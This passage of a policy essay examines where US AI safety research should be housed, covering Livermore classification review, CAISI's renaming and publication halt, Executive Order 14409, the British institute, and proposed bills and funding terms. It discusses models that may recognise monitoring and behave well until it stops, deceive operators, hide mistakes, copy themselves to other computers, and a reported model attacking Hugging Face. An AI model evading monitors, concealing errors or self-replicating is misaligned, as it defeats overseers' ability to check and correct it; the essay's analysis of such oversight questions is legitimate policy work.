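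Official interest in Claude continued after the order. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* quotes the Energy Department's top IT official saying "everybody wants" it. In September an appeals court let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its own systems, but Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. The February order could have ended the nuclear tests, although the dispute was unrelated to them.

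### A study that loses its main result

Suppose the five imagined researchers at Livermore want to know how a model answers questions that no single document answers. The model may answer a question about which river runs through a composer's birthplace by first working out the town and then the river. To test this, the researchers find the internal signals that represent the town and replace them with the signals for a different town. If the river in the answer changes, the model was joining two facts.

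Their sponsor asks whether the model can do the same with weapons information. Colleagues with clearances write 60 questions and run the experiment on a classified computer. In 12 cases, the model combines public facts into a correct answer that is secret. This becomes the paper's main result because it shows that a model anyone can download can work out nuclear secrets, and that researchers can watch it do so.

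A reviewer then compares the draft with the department's classification guides. The 12 questions and answers have to come out, along with the list of facts behind each answer. Every fact on the list is public, but the government considers the combination secret. The count of 12 out of 60 isn't weapons data, but the NNSA could classify it to avoid advertising the model to foreign weapons programmes. The river experiment, the method and the software remain in the draft.

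The paper can still appear in a journal, and other scientists can use the method. The reviewer acted properly by removing only the secret parts. But readers will not learn that the model worked out anything dangerous, and neither will companies with similar models unless the NNSA tells them privately, as it may have done with Anthropic.

The team could avoid some of this by choosing a stand-in subject before they start. The NNSA, which wrote its list of warning signs so that it could share them with Anthropic, could help them choose. An obscure industrial process might work if its details were hard to piece together but not secret. The researchers could then publish everything they found, though readers would still have to guess whether the result applied to nuclear weapons.

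### Does publishing safety research help the models?

Generous and colleagues, the Los Alamos scientists who proposed an isolated machine for studying rogue AI, have a different reason for secrecy. They point out that models train on public text, which includes the methods people use to detect malicious AI and their debates about how to counter it. They compare this to giving an adversary "our war plans."

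Publishing a way to monitor models can cause harm only if a company trains a model on the paper and the model retains enough to recognise when someone is monitoring it that way. The model must also have some reason to hide what it does. It would then behave well until the monitoring stopped.

The first two steps happen routinely, but the evidence on recognition is mixed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that the field lacks evaluations that hold up against models increasingly aware of being tested. This supports the worry that a model's good behaviour in a test may not last, but it does not show that published papers cause this awareness. A model could also recognise a test from unrealistic details, such as a simulated company whose employees never make typos.

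Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model, one without safety papers in its training text, and comparing how often each recognises a test. If both recognised tests equally often, keeping the papers secret would achieve little. Generous and colleagues offer no such comparison, so their argument is plausible but largely untested.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for specific test scenarios, which lose much of their value once the model has seen them. It is weaker for general methods, because a model trained on interpretability papers may be no better at disguising its internal signals. Nobody knows whether this will stay true of more capable models. For now, it seems reasonable to publish methods and keep test scenarios private while they are in use.

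AI companies could also remove papers on monitoring from their training text. The papers could then stay public, but models could still learn much of their content from blog posts and news articles, and a model that can search the web could look up the papers themselves.

Secrecy also has drawbacks that Generous and colleagues don't weigh, including the loss of replication. Suppose a Livermore team finds a signal that detects 95% of one model's deceptive answers, and another group tries it on a different model and detects only 60%. If the first result were secret, the second group might never run its experiment, and an agency could rely on the 95% figure for a model where it was wrong.

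Secrecy would also weaken outside criticism. Outsiders can work out that Anthropic's test set contained few harmless prompts because the company published three percentages. They could not have found this weakness from the 96% accuracy figure alone.

Secrecy would also limit how many developers could use the research. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. That is a sensible compromise for a nuclear classifier, but the approach might not reach a small company or a university. A dangerous model could come from any developer, including a foreign one that no US agency would brief on secret methods. Publishing the research would give all of them a chance to find the problem first.

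The Los Alamos paper relies on open research. Its evidence that models can deceive people comes from a published survey, and its evidence that models might copy themselves comes from tests that a British government institute published. The tighter secrecy its authors want might leave the next paper of this kind with less evidence to cite.

The government could impose that secrecy at Livermore through ordinary classification, while a university team funded by a foundation could publish the same method without asking anyone. If the five researchers expected their best work to be classified at Livermore, they would have a good reason to stay at their university and rent a smaller computer.

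## Civilian AI safety institutes and the turn to security, 2023 to 2026

The US government's main office for testing advanced AI models is part of the Department of Commerce, which designs no weapons. Yet its purpose has changed, it has had three names in three years, and in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. This suggests that the weapons mission is not the chief threat to AI safety research.

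### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The office began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after President Biden ordered work on making AI safe and trustworthy. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, its job was to do research, evaluate models and write guidance on evaluating them. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, became its head of AI safety. A consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, nonprofits and other organisations helped with its work.

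Its agenda began to narrow before the change of president. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls a public workshop in November 2023 at which NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked for every group to address bias and discrimination. NIST did not do this, and the society group became one on safety and security. Oduro campaigns for the subjects that lost out, but officials under Biden made the choice she describes.

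In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its other tasks were to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI and to argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's main role as more or less the same.

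Both descriptions are fair. The staff still tested models, but their new remit gave more weight to national security and to the interests of American companies. Helping American business is the Commerce Department's main mission, so the added weight on companies' interests is a mild case of bending in the strict sense, though no nuclear agency was involved.

In autumn 2026 the office took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the president ordered agencies to use his preferred term instead of "artificial intelligence".

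### The halt to publication

In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. White House officials had the announcement removed from the website. The next month, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued testing models for the government.

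There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers would help a criminal choose one. But the halt also affected findings that would not help an attacker. In August Representative Ro Khanna complained that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Lutnick had made foreign influence one of the center's subjects a year earlier.

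Some results still became public. In his letter, Khanna (2026) quoted a July evaluation by the center and its British counterpart, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

The halt was meant to last while agencies implemented the order, but it was apparently still in force that autumn. In November 2026 the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and received $10 million a year. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October the center did issue voluntary guidance, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, on AI agents that take significant actions without being told to (National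 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

The center's leadership had been unstable since spring. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior staff will answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had made the move necessary. The move's defenders told the Associated Press that closer contact with the White House might bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or hold back the center's findings to please AI companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders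 would struggle to find out while the results stay private.

Congress has struggled to find out more. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026)). She sent a similar complaint to the Department of Energy, so moving the center there would not obviously make it more accountable. Her position will soon be stronger, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and are promising to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)).

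Suppose the five imagined researchers had joined the center instead of Livermore and had finished a report in June 2026 on how a commercial chatbot hides its mistakes. Although the report contained nothing classified, an official could have stopped it with a phone call. At Livermore, they would have worked for a contractor instead of directly for the government, and the report would have gone through a classification review, which is slower but follows written guides. In this one respect, a weapons laboratory might protect unclassified research better than a civilian office close to the president.

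### Executive Order 14409

The June 2 order behind the halt, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the tests and choose a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model".

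A participating company gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These could include operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks or electricity companies, which would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing requirement.

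Commerce has a small role. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the three lead agencies must consult the department through the director of NIST, a requirement that was added late. The order does not mention CAISI. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

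In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The objection slightly overstates the director's control, because the order gives the NSA two partners in developing the tests. But all three are government agencies, and no outsider can check their work.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose the secret test has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, but faulty scoring on eight tasks rejects correct solutions. A model solves 64 tasks, including six of the faulty ones, so it scores 58 and is not covered. The company has no reason to complain, and no outside researcher can inspect the tasks. Publishing them would expose the fault but spoil the test. The sensible remedy is review by a second team that is allowed to see the tasks and has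 no stake in the result.

The Federation proposes something similar. It wants the Pentagon to appoint as outside assessors federally funded research and development centers, which work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE, the corporation that also manages JASON's contracts. These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order gives none.

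These assessors would be independent of the companies but not of the security agencies, because the candidates already work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. An assessor could probably correct a faulty score without upsetting its customer. It would be harder to tell the customer that the whole test measured the wrong thing. JASON lost its Pentagon contract in 2019, which shows how easily a sponsor can drop an adviser.

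The order also covers only cyberattacks. An agent could pass every cyberattack test and still do harm in ordinary use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. There is still no standard method for checking all the steps, and the order does not call for one.

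Even the unclassified parts of the system are hard for outsiders to examine. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported in August that the White House had finished its voluntary framework but had not disclosed its contents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in the autumn the administration declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework, although the two sides had reached an agreement after a lawsuit.

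### The British institute

In February 2025 the British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and are hard to stop. That spring it published tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. The tests break the job into steps, such as obtaining computing power, copying the model's weights and keeping the copy running, so researchers can see which steps a model can already do.

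Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff of the American one and almost six times the budget. The Associated Press puts the British budget at eight times the American one because it leaves out a loan that raises the American budget to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

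The British institute's findings also reach the public more often. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' reports listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though the American center may have reported some privately. Neither institute can force a company to act, but Transformer thinks the British one has more influence within its own government. When the Trump administration restricted access to Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

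The British institute has close ties to the intelligence agencies but still publishes. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Such ties therefore do not by themselves stop a safety institute from publishing. The American center stopped publishing because particular officials told it to, and it had no law of its own to cite.

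In June, the House science committee unanimously passed a bill that would give the center a statutory basis. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or ignore, but it would do less to ensure publication unless it also required the center to release its unclassified findings.

### What the security label buys

Critics of the security label think it excludes some people's problems from the start. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that it makes decisions about AI models look like matters for secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The record supports his point about neglected subjects, since both governments dropped or played down bias when they turned to security. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, neither institute is now likely to investigate.

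The defence of the "security" label is that it brings money and access to research on serious dangers. According to NIST, developers often give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse to discuss a dangerous virus, which leaves the tester unable to learn how much it could tell somebody who got round the refusal. A university team would rarely get a model without those safeguards. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the institute under Biden, when its name still contained the word "safety". Companies probably care more that it belongs to the government and can keep a secret than about the label.

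The center's funding has not increased since it was renamed in 2025. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, and Kratsios agreed in July that it could use more. Obernolte illustrated the urgency with OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That was a failure of control, which safety researchers had been working on for years under the old name.

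The five researchers' subject would fall between security and consumer protection. An official could treat a chatbot that hides its mistakes as a security problem if it works for the military, and as a consumer problem if it gives medical advice. The research would be much the same in both cases, but under the security label the team would have a strong reason to write its proposal around the military chatbot.

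### Safety research as an excuse

Most of these worries are about security agencies changing safety research, but Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations are weakening the standards the military has long applied to dangerous machines.

Their argument starts with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the wartime bomb project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the ordinary risk of daily life, and a much lower target for design. He thought experts should estimate the risk and society, through its elected institutions, should decide how much to accept. An engineer can then compare a reactor's estimated risk with the agreed limit.

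Khlaaf and Myers West say that no such number exists for AI. Without one, companies and safety groups have made their own judgements, citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They have also loosened the meaning of terms borrowed from engineering, such as "safety case", which traditionally means a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so passing a set of tests is weak evidence that it is fit for a particular military job. A general who hears that a model has passed its "safety evaluation" may think it has met a standard like those for aircraft.

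The paper is less fair to safety researchers, many of whom want companies to slow down and would welcome stricter standards. It also predates the incidents of 2026, which have made loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, though they do not show that AI threatens human existence. Its point about standards still applies directly to the weapons laboratories. Sandia's engineers worked to the one-in-a-million limit on accidental nuclear explosions, but nobody has set a comparable limit for a language model that answers questions about old warheads.

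If Livermore asked the five researchers whether such a model was safe to use, they might honestly report that their method caught 95% of its wrong answers. A manager in a hurry could take that as approval, but a safety engineer would ask how many wrong answers the method missed, what each could cause, and who had decided that this was acceptable. At 10,000 questions a year and a 4% error rate, the model would give 400 wrong answers, and the method would miss 20 of them.

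## Proposals to host safety research at the laboratories, and terms that would protect it

Since 2024, senators have introduced two bills that would put AI safety work in the Department of Energy. Neither has become law, and neither would give researchers a right to publish. The proposals from late 2026 mostly involve other agencies, so a team that wanted to work at Livermore on its own terms would have to negotiate most of those terms itself.

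### Two bills for the Department of Energy

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act in July 2024. Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024) describes a plan to use leading AI models on the laboratories' scientific data, much of it classified. U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* also defines alignment as "a field of AI safety research" that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and would have given the department three years to start alignment research.

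The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years and at least eight research centres at national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but a safety team needs this kind of guaranteed multi-year minimum to protect it when budgets shrink.

The bill offered much less freedom over research questions. Each centre had to pursue a goal central to the department's mission in science, energy and national security, and the bill counted the NNSA as part of the department. A separate programme would have studied AI risks, including models that deceive their operators, which is close to what the five imagined researchers want to study. The Secretary of Energy would have run it in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and the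 head of the NSA. The bill gave outside scientists no consulting role in this programme. The department would have reported its findings to Congress every year, but the bill set no rules on publishing papers.

A committee's revised version of the bill, which Congress later printed, kept the definition of alignment and the security agencies' role. *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct. If it were revived unchanged, the intelligence director might have more influence than its sponsors expected, because the present director, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force on "super intelligence" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

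Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described it as a sign that both parties still wanted to address the largest AI risks, despite White House warnings about regulation. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to join a testing programme at the department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

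Interpretability researchers would value those weights, which companies rarely share. But the programme would consist of classified testing, including any "independent third-party assessments", which the department would arrange only where feasible. Developers would get a report on their own models, and Congress would get recommendations, updated yearly, that summarise the test results. The bill does not require the department to tell the public anything. It also does not specify which part of the department would do the testing, so the NNSA could do it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

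CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release results from the government's existing voluntary tests or say who took part.

The page *S. 2938* on LegisLetter, an unofficial bill tracker, shows no action on the 2025 bill since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

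### Proposals that look elsewhere

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Under these agreements, testers would attack an AI system to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and interpretability researchers would then try to explain and repair them. For example, if testers got a model to repeat a secret from its training data, researchers might look for where the model stored the secret and try to remove it without damaging the rest of the model.

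This is useful work, but the research questions would come from what the testers discover. One of the memo's examples is a Pentagon project to assess AI systems for the battlefield. The memo suggests agencies such as DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI as partners, but it names no Department of Energy laboratory and proposes no terms for publication. No agency is obliged to follow its recommendations.

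Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes frontier AI proposals, most of which would regulate companies and give the work to civilian agencies. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an exception that relies on the NSA.

| Proposal, 2026 | Where the main role would go | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Introduced in June; under revision |
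| SAFE AI Act | NIST | Part of Senator Mark Warner's July framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, with independent auditors | Outlined on October 7 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Introduced on November 10; in two House committees |

The framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, comes closest to providing public accountability. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) calls for "transparent" standards and an independent audit before a company releases a covered model. The framework would create work for safety researchers, but auditing a finished model differs from studying why models conceal mistakes.

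The unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced in January. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to help write legislation. Its members could include terms on publication and funding in any bill that sends research to the laboratories.

### Seven terms

A team should get its terms in a signed agreement before it moves to Livermore, and preferably in law as well. The NNSA would have to sign too, because the contractor that runs the laboratory cannot promise computers and buildings that belong to the government.

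The team would first need a sponsor outside the NNSA, such as the Office of Science, the National Science Foundation or a private foundation. This would mainly protect the researchers' control over which questions they study, as a civilian sponsor did for the genome biologists at Livermore. The protection fails if the sponsor's priorities change. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who oversees the department's science programmes, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to the Genesis Mission. Even if he is right, a team that relied on his office alone would be vulnerable to such a diversion. A second funder with a separate contract would reduce the risk.

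Guaranteed hours on an unclassified computer, like the laser time reserved for basic science, would protect the team's access when the machine is busy. The laboratory would have to replace any hours it took back. The agreement should also limit how long jobs can wait in the queue, or the team might receive most of its hours in the last month of the year. The guarantee could still fail if Livermore had no other unclassified machine with spare capacity.

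Publication should be the default. A reviewer would have perhaps 30 days to mark what must be removed, and the team would then publish the rest. In 1996 genome centres agreed to release new sequence data within about a day. Under a similar default in the American AI Security Act, companies could release a model if the government missed its deadline for reviewing it.

Publishing Restricted Data remains illegal even if reviewers miss their deadline, however, so a researcher who took silence as permission could be prosecuted. A late review should therefore go automatically to a named senior official, who would have to clear the paper or identify the classified passages by a second deadline. Officials could still classify more of the paper than necessary.

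The team would also need a site that foreign researchers can enter. Livermore and Sandia's neighbouring California site share an open campus outside the high-security area, where visitors without clearances can do unclassified work with laboratory staff. Researchers who work there, away from secret material, have less of it to remove from their papers before publication. The campus also lets the team hire people for their skills rather than their citizenship. But foreign visitors still need government approval, and officials can tighten the rules or take months to decide. The campus would also be little help if the team's computer were on a classified network.

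An outside board with several funders would choose its own members, as JASON does, but could also publish its conclusions. Publication would make it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding, since the laboratory would not control the only account of it. The board might fail without anyone noticing if the laboratory gave it incomplete records, so the agreement should let its members interview researchers without a manager present.

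Unwelcome findings need some direct protection too. The team could publish a short description of each major study before starting it, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared. Scientists from outside the laboratory would decide on renewal based on the quality of the work, not on whether its conclusions helped the sponsor. Ben Santer kept his job at Livermore after the climate report of 1995, but he had no comparable guarantee. Even under this renewal rule, a sponsor can nearly always give another reason for ending a project. If money is short everywhere, the researchers may never prove that they lost funding because of their findings.

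The last term is a right to leave with data and code. The team would release its software under an open licence from the start and keep an up-to-date copy of its unclassified data at a university. It could then continue elsewhere if the laboratory broke its promises, just as the climate archive survived the closure of Livermore's server because other sites held the data. This would also protect the research if money ran out and weaken any threat to end the project. But the team could not take classified results or a company's model weights. Its members might also have houses and families in Livermore, and might find it easier to take a weapons job at the same laboratory than to move.

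### A $50 million programme

Suppose the five researchers' project grows into a programme with a budget of $50 million a year, about 1.4% of the $3.7 billion that Antoun gives as Livermore's annual budget. It would spend $35 million on 100 staff, at an average of $350,000 each including overheads, $10 million on computing and $5 million on everything else.

If the main sponsor pays for the whole programme and cuts its contribution by 40% in the second year, the programme loses $20 million, or the cost of employing 57 people. The NNSA could replace that money with 0.7% of the roughly $2.8 billion requested for weapons activities at Livermore in fiscal 2027. A manager trying to save the 57 jobs would find the offer hard to refuse, even if it came with a request to study a model for weapons designers.

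With the protective terms, the Office of Science pays $30 million and a foundation pays $20 million. The same 40% cut by the Office of Science costs the programme $12 million a year. A reserve that covers six months of the lost funding reduces the first-year loss to $6 million, or the cost of 17 people. The money has to be set aside before the cut, because an agency cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided. The programme might still have to shrink the following year, but its managers would have time to look for another civilian sponsor.

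Moving a computer to a classified network could damage the programme more than a budget cut. If the programme expects a million node-hours a year on a Livermore machine and the laboratory moves the machine after three months, the programme loses 750,000 of those hours. Members with clearances could continue on the classified network, but the foreign researchers would have to stop, and the cleared members might soon be working mostly on classified models.

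If the agreement requires six months' notice, the team can work until the end of the ninth month and loses only 250,000 node-hours. Oak Ridge's computer, Frontier, could supply that many in about 27 hours if the team used the whole machine. Frontier's nodes differ from Livermore's, however, and the Office of Science would have to agree to the exchange in advance because Livermore cannot give away time on Frontier. Otherwise the laboratory could buy time from a commercial provider. At an assumed $10 per node-hour, replacing the lost time would cost $2.5 million with notice or $7.5 million without it.

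Suppose the team writes a 20-page paper showing that a commercial model hides its mistakes when it summarises long documents, and two of the pages describe tests on old warhead records. Without the terms, a reviewer objects to those two pages, the sponsor's office calls the rest "sensitive", and nobody has a deadline to decide. The paper appears nine months later. By then, hospitals have used the faulty model without a warning, and the company has replaced it.

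Under the terms, the reviewer removes the two pages within 30 days and the team publishes the other 18. The sponsor can still ask an authorised official to classify the method itself, and the agreement cannot override that official's decision. If the method is classified, the outside board can tell Congress and the public that the department has withheld a safety paper, but hospitals would still not know what was wrong with the model.

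The terms would do most to protect access to the computer and least to prevent a determined attempt at secrecy. They would also burden Livermore, which would have to reserve computing time for people it does not direct and have its reviewers meet deadlines while handling weapons papers. The laboratory might accept this in return for new money and skilled staff. If it refused the terms while the programme was new and small, it would be unlikely to offer them later.

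### Splitting the work between two sites

Another option is to do most of the research at an open-science laboratory and only the classified part at a weapons laboratory. For example, Argonne could receive $42 million of the $50 million and Livermore $8 million for a classified annex. The Argonne team would choose its own questions, hire foreign researchers and publish its work. The annex would handle tests that need nuclear secrets, such as checking whether a chatbot's weapons advice is correct.

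The department's open-science laboratories already release some material on AI safety. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package for AI coding tools, with guidance on safety and on testing and monitoring AI agents. Staff from the Pacific Northwest and Berkeley laboratories led the team that made it. The department invites anyone to adapt the package, but it is much harder to release a finding that embarrasses the sponsor than guidance that researchers want.

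The split would limit the damage if the annex became a weapons project, because 84% of the money would be elsewhere. It would also remove most of the reason to negotiate over Livermore's computers. The attempted cuts to climate research suggest that Argonne would still need several of the seven terms, especially a second funder and protection for unwelcome findings.

Running two sites would cost more than running one because the programme would need secure rooms, a second computer and another set of managers. If these cost $3 million a year, they would take 6% of the budget, enough to employ eight or nine researchers. New annex staff would also have to wait for clearances before they could do much.

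Secrecy could create scientific problems as well. If staff at the annex found that one of Argonne's published methods worked badly on questions about warheads, and the result was classified, they could not explain the failure to colleagues at Argonne, who might keep recommending the method for other uses where it fails in the same way. Staff at the annex could try to reproduce the failure on a harmless subject instead, but this would take time and might not work.

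AI companies might also agree to send their most capable models only to a secure site. The annex would then have the models that safety researchers most want to study, which would create pressure to move money and people from Argonne to Livermore. A fixed limit on the annex's share of the budget would prevent this, but some of the strongest models might then go untested.
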